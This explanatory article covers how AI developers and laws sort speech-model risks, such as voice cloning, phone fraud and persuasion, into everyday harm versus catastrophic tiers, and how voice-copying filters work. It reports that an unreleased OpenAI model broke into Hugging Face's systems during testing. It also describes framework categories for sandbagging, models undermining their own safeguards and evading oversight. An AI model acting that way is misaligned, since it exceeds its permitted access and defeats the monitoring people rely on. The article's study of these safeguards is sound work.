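# How risks from speech-capable AI models are classified as everyday harm or catastrophic risk

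## What speech-capable models do and the two tiers of risk

Speech-capable AI models produce spoken language, and many also take speech as input. Businesses use them to answer customer calls, publishers to narrate audiobooks, and travellers to translate conversations live. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The same abilities have harmful uses. A model that can book a restaurant table by phone could also persuade someone to make a bank transfer. Speech can also reveal details about a person that typed text doesn't, such as their accent.

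Developers sort the risks from speech-capable AI models into two tiers. The lower tier is everyday harm, such as scams, privacy breaches and emotional dependence on an assistant. Developers handle these through product safeguards and usage policies. The upper tier is catastrophic risk, which covers capability areas that a developer singles out because they could lead to harm far more severe than a single scam causes. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the standard examples. Companies name the tiers differently, and at least one voice risk, persuasion, has moved between them.

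### From reading aloud to holding a conversation

A text-to-speech model turns written words into audio. One current product is Eleven v4, which the voice company ElevenLabs launched in September 2026. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes a system that works out tone and pacing from the text and accepts stage directions in brackets, such as for laughter or an angry French accent. The model does not choose the words, so anyone who wants to use it to deceive a listener has to write the script or have a language model (a system that generates text) write it.

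Voice cloning means generating speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person. Products usually do this with a text-to-speech model that takes a voice sample as well as a text. One example is Voxtral TTS, from the French company Mistral. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) puts the shortest workable sample at about three seconds. The model builds its output in slices, 12.5 for each second of audio. For each slice, a large network predicts a code for the content of the speech, a second network fills in the acoustic detail, and a decoder turns the result into sound. The model doesn't need retraining for a new voice, because the sample steers the output. Voxtral also copies the speaker's rhythm, pauses and stumbles, and it can carry a voice into another language. Given a French speaker's sample and an English text, it produces English with a French accent.

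Cloning a voice can take as little as three seconds of audio, which is shorter than most voicemail greetings. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) usefully treats cloning as one task within voice generation. Eleven v4 also clones voices. Often the only difference between an ordinary narration tool and an impersonation tool is whose recording the company lets a customer upload.

Neither kind of model can hold a conversation by itself. The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature combined three models in what engineers call a cascaded system. One model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. The system was slow, and the language model didn't receive anything the transcript left out.

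A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces spoken audio directly, without separate transcription and voice-synthesis programs. Google's live dialogue models work this way. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model of that name accepts streams of audio, video, images or text and returns audio and text. Ouyang and Jaganathan announced the newest models, Gemini 3.8 Live and its Extended Thinking variant, in September 2026 in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*.

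Removing the transcript changes the risks of both input and output. The model receives the voice itself, which contains information it could use to recognise a speaker or guess the speaker's background. It also generates the voice as well as the words, so it could in principle answer in a voice that nobody selected, which a text-only filter would miss.

Most speech-to-speech models before 2026 took turns. They waited for a silence, treated it as the end of the user's turn, and then replied, so they could interrupt a user who had paused to think. A full-duplex model listens while it speaks. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on another program. It says "mhmm" while the user is talking. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (2026)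 gives live translation as an example of something the older voice mode could not do. Full duplex also makes supervision harder, because the continuous conversation leaves no natural moment to inspect a finished reply before the user hears it.

GPT-Live-1 also relies on delegation, in which a voice model hands a harder task to a stronger model in the background and speaks the result. If a user's question needs a web search, for example, GPT-Live-1 passes it on, keeps the conversation going while the other model works, and then reads out the answer. At launch the background model was GPT-5.5. Since September 2026, outside developers have also been able to build on GPT-Live-1 and choose the background model, either one of OpenAI's, such as GPT-6 Astra, or another company's (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The API release also added support for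 telephone calls and a process for customers to apply for custom voices. Callers therefore interact with a combination of models, and a safety rating for the voice model alone covers only part of that combination.

### The documents and tests behind a classification

Risks are sorted into tiers mostly in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it measures, at what thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. At these levels, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

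A system card, which Google calls a model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model or a small family of models. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it knows about and the safeguards it added. A framework sets rules in advance for many models, and the card records how the developer applied them to a particular one. The developer writes both, so the card reflects its choice of tests as well as their results.

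Some of those tests begin with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave before release. For GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outsiders who together spoke 45 languages (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). They worked in four phases between March and June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested an early version through single exchanges of audio or text. By the last, 65 people were holding real-time conversations through the iPhone app, as a customer would. OpenAI gave the testers an open-ended brief to find new abilities, look for new risks, and attack the safeguards as the company built them. It then turned their findings into structured tests it could repeat on later versions of the model.

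### Two parts of one system card

OpenAI's classification of voice risks began with the GPT-4o System Card, dated 8 August 2024. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single neural network. The card focuses on speech and presents the risks in two separate parts.

The first part, which OpenAI headed "observed safety challenges, evaluations and mitigations", covers problems that speech adds to a text model. The first is unauthorized voice generation, in which the model speaks in a voice outside the approved set, possibly a real person's. Another is speaker identification, in which a model names someone from the sound of their voice. OpenAI also distinguished ungrounded inference, which is guessing things about a speaker that audio alone cannot settle, such as intelligence or religion, from sensitive trait attribution, which is guessing things a voice may plausibly reveal, such as accent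 or nationality. The list also includes worse service for people with certain accents, spoken instructions for illegal acts, and erotic or violent speech, which OpenAI restricted because it may affect people more when heard than when read. Most entries describe the risk, then the safeguard, and then report a measurement of how well the safeguard works.

The second part contains the Preparedness Framework evaluations. In 2024 these covered four categories of risk, which were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Model autonomy means a model's capacity to copy itself out of its developer's control, improve itself or acquire resources. Each category receives a score such as low, medium or high, and the highest of the four becomes the model's overall score.

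OpenAI ran its evaluations for catastrophic risk on GPT-4o's text abilities, and persuasion was the only category it also tested in audio. Relying mostly on text is sensible because a recipe for a pathogen contains the same information whether a model writes it or reads it aloud. The reasoning is weaker for any attack that depends on a person believing a voice on the phone.

Two risks did not fit this two-part layout well. Misinformation appears in the first part with a pointer to the persuasion tests in the second, because red teamers worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an emotional voice. Emotional reliance, the risk that users come to depend on the model for companionship, appears in neither part, but OpenAI discussed it in a later chapter on societal impacts and promised further study.

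GPT-Live replaced the voice mode that the card describes and became the default for ChatGPT Voice in July 2026, although users can still reach the older modes as legacy versions where they remain available. The developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, noted that the previous mode had been running on a model from the GPT-4o era, so the 2024 generation stayed in use for a long time.

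OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) again separates voice safety tests and red teaming from the Preparedness Framework section. Emotional reliance is now among the tested everyday harms. Catastrophic risk now consists of three Tracked Categories, OpenAI's term for the areas it measures at each covered release: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is no longer included. Google DeepMind divides its cards in much the same way, with one section on ethics and content safety and another on frontier safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), which covers translation and transcription models, keeps that division.

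The main voice risks usually fall into the tiers as follows.

| Risk | Example | Usual tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice copying | A model speaks as a real person who never agreed to it | Everyday harm |
| Phone fraud | An automated caller poses as a bank | Everyday harm |
| Speaker identification | A model names a stranger from a recording | Everyday harm |
| Guesses about a speaker | A model infers religion or nationality from a voice | Everyday harm |
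| Emotional reliance | A user withdraws from friends in favour of an assistant | Everyday harm |
| Erotic or violent speech | A model acts out a violent scene aloud | Everyday harm |
| Persuasion | A model shifts listeners' political opinions | Catastrophic for OpenAI in 2024, but not a Tracked Category in 2026 |
| Help with weapons or cyberattack | A spoken answer gives steps towards a biological weapon | Catastrophic |

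### What depends on the tier

Who reviews a risk depends on its tier. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the catastrophic categories. It recommended GPT-4o's scores in 2024 and reviewed the GPT-Live launch two years later. The teams that train the model, write the usage policies and run the filters handle everyday harms. For content safety, Google DeepMind lists internal safety and responsibility teams, specialist human evaluators and an ethics and safety review before release.

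The classification also determines what counts as evidence. Tests for everyday harm mostly measure behaviour, such as how often the model refuses to name a speaker or how often a filter catches the model using the wrong voice. Tests in the catastrophic categories measure the most the model can do when the developer tries hard to draw the ability out. For the biological tests, OpenAI trained a research-only version of GPT-4o that would answer dangerous questions without refusing. A model that imitates voices very well but has a reliable filter will do well on a behavioural test, because the filter is part of what OpenAI is testing. If voice copying were a catastrophic category, OpenAI would presumably have to measure how well the model can imitate people with the filter switched off, and say in advance what level of ability would be too high.

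Under its 2024 rules for catastrophic risk, OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored high in any category until safeguards brought the score down to medium. The card sets no comparable threshold for the observed safety challenges. OpenAI can still hold back a feature over an everyday harm. During the limited first trial of Advanced Voice Mode, for example, it instructed the model not to sing at all, as a precaution over copyright. But that was a product decision, which the company could reverse without crossing any published threshold.

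Everyday harms are the lower tier of risk, but some of the most intrusive controls in these products exist for them. GPT-4o's voice mode allowed only preset voices, and a separate program checked the output against the chosen voice as the model spoke and cut it off if the two did not match. With GPT-Live, OpenAI checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. The system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI also uses automated monitors that can end calls for biological and chemical risks, so the two tiers share some safeguards. Under the 2024 rule, a catastrophic category that scored below high required no further reduction before release, whereas the voice check ran in every conversation.

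The lower tier has no fixed standard, and practice varies by product. OpenAI limits GPT-Live in ChatGPT to predefined voices. ElevenLabs, whose customers use it partly to clone voices, asks them to pass a live voice check before cloning a voice. The company acknowledges that the check can show only that the requester was present and taking part, and cannot guarantee that the recording is of the requester's own voice. Its terms of service make the customer responsible for authorised use.

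## The bar a risk must clear to count as catastrophic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025) sets the bar for catastrophic risk at "severe harm", which a footnote on its first page defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The rest of the company's upper tier depends on this definition. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, are one of the few deliberate acts outside war that would clearly meet it.

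In the footnote, OpenAI doesn't specify that the damage must come from a single event, and it gives no period over which to add up losses. One cyberattack that cost $300 billion would clearly count. A million small thefts with the same total cost might also count if cost were the only test, but OpenAI's other criteria make this unlikely.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI commits to measuring a capability at each covered release only if its risk meets five criteria: it must be severe, plausible, measurable, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits Meta's framework, published a little earlier in 2025, as part of the inspiration for these criteria.

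A risk is plausible if OpenAI can trace a causal path from what the model can do to the severe harm. OpenAI's biological tests follow such a path through five stages: having the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it. If a model could help a beginner past the obstacles at each stage, it would be easy to explain how the model contributed to any resulting deaths. A general fear that speech-capable models will damage society would not count as plausible, because nobody has laid out the steps from the models' abilities to that damage.

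A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or borrow a test whose results closely follow the potential for harm. In biology, the company can ask a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. In cybersecurity, it can test whether a model can break into a protected system. Nuclear risks are harder to measure because much of the expertise is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. In 2025 it took nuclear and radiological threats off the list of areas it measures at every release, although nuclear weapons had not become less dangerous. A very grave risk can fail this criterion if no adequate test for it exists.

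OpenAI applies the numerical definition in its severity criterion, which an area meets if at least one credible scenario would cause severe harm. The typical case can be far milder. Most cyberattacks kill nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, but cybersecurity still qualifies because a model that could break into almost any software might let one person hack military or industrial systems. For biology, OpenAI's reference point is an agent that could kill millions, as lethal and contagious as those in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control.

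OpenAI calls an outcome net new if people could not already bring it about with existing tools, and it suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline. The comparison covers the scale of the attack, the kind of attacker and the cost. Skilled criminals were breaking into company networks long before language models existed, but a model that let one untrained person attack a thousand companies at once would introduce a new scale and a new kind of attacker. This makes the criterion looser than its name suggests, since automation can make almost any crime cheaper.

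Finally, the severe harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. A power cut caused by a cyberattack meets the first condition, while a contagious pathogen, which may take weeks to spread, meets the second because nobody can undo its release. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to AI self-improvement, which it fears could accelerate AI research in a way that outsiders would struggle to track and might be unable to reverse. Harms that build up slowly and that society could still correct do not qualify. That probably excludes emotional dependence on a voice assistant, and it also counts against fraud, since the losses occur one victim at a time.

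Voice risks probably stay out of the catastrophic tier mainly because they don't meet the criteria for severity and speed. A developer can measure how well a model copies a voice and can easily trace how a copied voice leads to a stolen payment. It is much harder to describe how such thefts would add up to hundreds of billions of dollars before anyone could respond.

### Tracked Categories, Research Categories and thresholds

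A capability that meets all five criteria can become a Tracked Category. OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories, which are areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. For these, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm could happen, developing better tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where it can. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and can recommend changes to the framework.

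OpenAI's waiting list includes nuclear and radiological threats, sandbagging (performing worse on a safety test than in real use), a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, and its ability to survive and spread without human help. The remaining entry, long-range autonomy, matters most for voice. It covers a model that carries out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI's description includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. This is commonly done by phone. OpenAI's framework therefore covers deceiving people by voice, but only as a possible step in a larger attack.

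Persuasion is in neither group because OpenAI decided that it did not fit the criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported this change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* the day after the framework was released.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for each Tracked Category, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI removed the older low and medium levels because they played no practical part in its decisions.

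| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a beginner with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat by itself when it has access to laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
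| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | The model fully automates AI research, or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

When a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. High in self-improvement specifically requires tighter security around the model. Critical capability also triggers requirements during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The framework commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough at that level.

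OpenAI decides in several stages whether a model has crossed a threshold. It first runs automated tests, for which it chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a crossing. As with GPT-4o, it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives that version the best available tools. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside testing, before it makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

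It is debatable how far these thresholds work as fixed rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticised company thresholds that are mostly qualitative and not clearly linked to particular tests. OpenAI's thresholds largely fit that description. "Meaningful" help for a beginner could be a modest improvement or a very large one, and the framework includes no test scores to settle which. The Critical level for self-improvement is more precise, because it gives a rate of progress to compare against.

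Another problem, according to the 2025 essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it had no model with such capabilities and expected to update the rules before it did. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. New monitoring of its most capable models added roughly 20% to the computing costs of the work being monitored.

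On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The update OpenAI had expected to make first did not arrive in time, but the threshold still affected what the company did.

### How Google works backwards from the harm

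Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then determines the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow each path, and calls that minimum a Critical Capability Level.

A model reaches Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps a group with limited money and equipment prepare an attack and thereby adds to the expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could give that much help with a biological attack without having a top biologist's expertise. A model reaches the cybersecurity threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at the same scale.

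Google doesn't include a number of deaths or a dollar amount in any of these thresholds. This avoids false precision, but makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one. Google addresses this by running what it calls early warning evaluations and setting alert thresholds below the Critical Capability Levels, so that a model should trigger a closer look before it becomes dangerous.

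Version 3.1 also introduced a lower set of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels, which differ from OpenAI's Tracked Categories despite the similar name. A model reaches one when it could contribute to significant but not severe harm. In Google's weapons category, the level applies when a model gives groups with low or medium resources enough help to create a material risk of such an attack. The level for stealth and situational awareness applies when Google can no longer rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control by understanding its surroundings and evading basic oversight.

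Google assesses how much risk would remain after safeguards at both Tracked and Critical Capability Levels. At a Critical Capability Level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. Tracked Capability Levels are therefore a middle tier between everyday harm and catastrophe, with a test and a formal review. Google has not yet created one for cybersecurity or manipulation, so the middle tier doesn't cover deceiving people by voice.

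Google has a Critical Capability Level for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so add to expected harm at a severe scale. A persuasive speech-to-speech model could in principle reach this level, but a model that merely helped an individual scammer would not.

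Google and OpenAI weigh the speed of harm differently. A harm that people would feel slowly and could still repair fails one of OpenAI's conditions for tracking. Google also expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly, and it thinks social defences could work. It uses these points to argue against very expensive security for such models, but it keeps manipulation on its list of risks. Google's approach seems better suited to a risk that is uncertain but possibly very large, because the company still has to look for it.

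### Five other companies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies with documents of this kind. Anthropic's policy below dates from July 2026, and the entries for Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI describe the frameworks those companies published in 2025.

| Company and framework | Main catastrophic areas | How the company sets the bar |
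| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence; the definition has no figure for deaths or money |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model would uniquely enable a specified catastrophic scenario |
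| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Capability thresholds for severe risks to public safety |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Four risk levels, from low to critical |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Includes a limit on behaviour: a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

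The companies largely agree about weapons and, except for Anthropic's policy, about cyberattacks. None of them treats voice copying or phone fraud as a separate category. They differ much more in how they set the bar. Meta asks what a model would make possible, whereas xAI bases its limit on restricted requests on how the finished product behaves. A very capable model with good refusal training could therefore stay within xAI's limit and still raise concern under Meta's test.

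Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the highest bar of the group in its general definition. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Some of its individual thresholds are more concrete. The one for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic considers a model dangerous if it could replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

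The wording of these policies changes often. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February and revised the threshold for new weapons in May to match the threat more closely. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since the February rewrite, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

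OpenAI and Google also take competitors' releases into account. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the competitor's. Google considers whether similarly capable models are already available with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every company applied it, protection could weaken over time without any change to the thresholds.

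### Lower bars in law

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws set a much lower bar for catastrophic risk than OpenAI does.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is more than a hundred times the Act's dollar threshold.

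The Act also limits the kinds of incident that count. An incident counts only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes theft by false pretences, which means getting someone's property by lying to them.

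The theft clause comes closer to covering voice fraud than anything in OpenAI's Tracked Categories. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to deceive a bank employee, the clause probably doesn't apply, however much money is stolen, because the criminal is directing the deception. If an AI agent chooses its own targets, calls them and collects the payments without supervision, its conduct would fit the clause, but the losses would still have to exceed $1 billion in a single incident. The definition doesn't settle whether ten thousand calls from the same system count as one incident or as separate incidents.

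Developers covered by the Act must publish a framework for catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic, they must also publish reports before releasing powerful new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they face monetary penalties for breaking their commitments. These duties depend on the model's size as well as its abilities. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A small text-to-speech model almost certainly falls far below that threshold, even if it copies voices perfectly.

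New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that committed certain crimes with no meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Its duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

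European law takes a broader view of risk. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights, without setting a number of deaths. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four risks for them to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Because manipulation is included, a developer following the Code has to consider how its model could distort people's behaviour on a large scale, even if its own framework doesn't treat persuasion as catastrophic.

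### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI deals with this mismatch by keeping two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It is both the public framework that California requires and a public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own statement of which risks matter most. It uses its own definitions and does not depend on legal computing thresholds.

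OpenAI's governance framework uses the lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it covers all four of the Code's systemic risks. Loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI can therefore classify a risk as systemic in this framework without including it in the tracked list in its other document.

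The law lowered the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic by a factor of more than a hundred, but OpenAI's capability thresholds hardly changed. OpenAI divides biological and cyber risks into three tiers in the governance framework, and it describes the upper two in almost the same words as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. A model has to give a beginner meaningful help with a known biological threat to reach either the second tier or High.

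Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing a model beforehand. This argument is partly convincing for influence operations, because a single message may look harmless until an investigator finds thousands like it. But monitoring can only detect a campaign that has already begun, and it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

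Anthropic also keeps the numbers in California's legal definition out of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It deals with them in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, these are biological weapons, large-scale cyber operations, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. Unlike the EU's list, the proposal does not include manipulation, the risk most closely tied to conversation.

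### Laws for everyday voice harms

Other laws apply to voice risks below the catastrophic tier, and most of them don't depend on how powerful the model is. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under existing telephone law, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them in robocalls. The Federal Trade Commission's rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies has been in force since April 2024. The agency also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover a fake call from a relative, but had not adopted that extension by the end of 2025. The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its labelling duties. Providers must tell people when they are talking to an AI system and mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, and those who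 publish deepfakes must disclose them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marking. None of these rules requires a minimum number of victims, so a single call can break them.

### The objection to a list of named threats

OpenAI's criteria favour dangers that people already understand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion partly on these grounds in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), arguing that the whole point of such a framework is to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. A danger fails the plausibility criterion if nobody has worked out how it would unfold, and the measurability criterion if nobody has built a good test for it. Both failures are more likely when a danger is new, which is also when attention would help most.

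OpenAI says it sets the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that the rest of its safety work covers many lesser harms. Requiring risks to be measurable also makes practical sense, because a company can't act on a threshold if it can't tell when a model has crossed it. A company that tracked every conceivable danger would run many poor tests and might neglect the few good ones.

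The Research Categories partly answer Mowshowitz, because OpenAI can use them to study risks it can't yet measure well. But OpenAI chose not to put persuasion there either. Limited attention is a good reason to rank risks, though it doesn't explain why a risk just below the bar should have no published threshold at all. Google's Tracked Capability Levels show that a developer can create something in between.

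OpenAI can also misjudge a risk that it does track. Cybersecurity had been on its list since the first version of the framework, with specialist tests and written thresholds. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to test for risks outside the list.

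## Impersonation: how developers stop a model from copying voices

Voice copying is one of the easier voice risks to control, because a company can decide in advance whose voice its product uses. OpenAI offers a short list of voices in ChatGPT and blocks the rest. This restriction removes little that users need, since almost nobody needs ChatGPT to imitate a particular person. The filter only has to check whether two pieces of audio sound like the same speaker. Biological risks are harder to filter because the same explanation of a virus may help a student or someone planning to cause harm, so a filter has to assess both what the words mean and what the person probably wants them for.

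The likely damage also fits the lower tier, because a copied voice usually deceives one person or company at a time. The damage isn't clearly net new by OpenAI's standard either, since criminals were already using cloned voices before 2021.

In 2024 OpenAI described a deliberate and an accidental form of the risk. A user can upload a clip of somebody and ask for a speech in that person's voice, perhaps to commit fraud or spread a false story. The model can also change voice without anyone asking.

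### Preset voices and a check on the output

GPT-4o can copy voices, and OpenAI used that ability to create ChatGPT's preset voices. The company worked with voice actors who agreed to have their voices copied, and the model imitates whichever one the user picks. Removing the ability would have left ChatGPT without these voices, so OpenAI restricted which voices the model would copy.

OpenAI started to address voice copying in GPT-4o during post-training, when a developer teaches a model how to behave after it has learned from its main body of data. In the audio examples, the system message (material the model receives before the conversation starts) contained a sample of the permitted voice, and the model's reply used that voice. From these examples, GPT-4o learned to keep to that voice, whatever voices it heard from the user.

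Training of this kind makes a wrong voice unlikely but can't rule it out, so OpenAI also checked the output with a separate classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories, in this case matching and non-matching voices. Users can't give the classifier instructions, so even if someone persuades GPT-4o to do an impression, the classifier still checks the audio.

Accidental impersonation occurred in testing, though rarely. In *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission*, Tangermann described a clip that OpenAI released with the card, in which GPT-4o shouts "No!" for no obvious reason and then continues in a voice close to the user's. OpenAI didn't give a cause. Tangermann suggested that noise in the input might lead the model to treat the user's voice as one to copy. That seems plausible, because the model predicts what comes next from audio that includes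 the user's speech, so it can continue in the user's voice just as it can in an actor's.

In such a case, the model copies the listener's own voice, so the immediate harm is mostly a nasty surprise. But the clip also showed that post-training had not removed the model's ability to copy voices. OpenAI still listed unintentional voice generation as a weakness of the model, and relied on the classifier to make the remaining risk "minimal".

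### What the 2024 figures mean

In August 2024, OpenAI reported that the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it catches, was 1.0 both in English and in other languages. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. These figures are out of date because they describe the voice mode that GPT-Live replaced as the default.

A precision of 0.96 means that about 4 of every 100 English conversations the classifier cut off were stopped by mistake. In other languages, about 5 of every 100 were. OpenAI acknowledged that it might be disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary and treated this as a product quality problem.

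Precision depends heavily on how common real deviations are in the test, so a precision of 0.96 does not by itself mean that the classifier would wrongly cut off 4 in every 100 conversations. Suppose the test had contained 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal replies. With perfect recall, the classifier would correctly flag all 1,000 deviations, and a precision of 0.96 would imply about 42 false alarms, or roughly 4% of the normal replies. If only 1 real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, the same classifier would correctly stop 100 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly stop about 4,200, so nearly all of its cut-offs would be errors.

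OpenAI's product probably hung up on fewer than one call in 24, because customers would have complained loudly about a rate that high. But OpenAI didn't publish the mix of clips in its test, so nobody outside the company can convert 0.96 into a rate of dropped calls.

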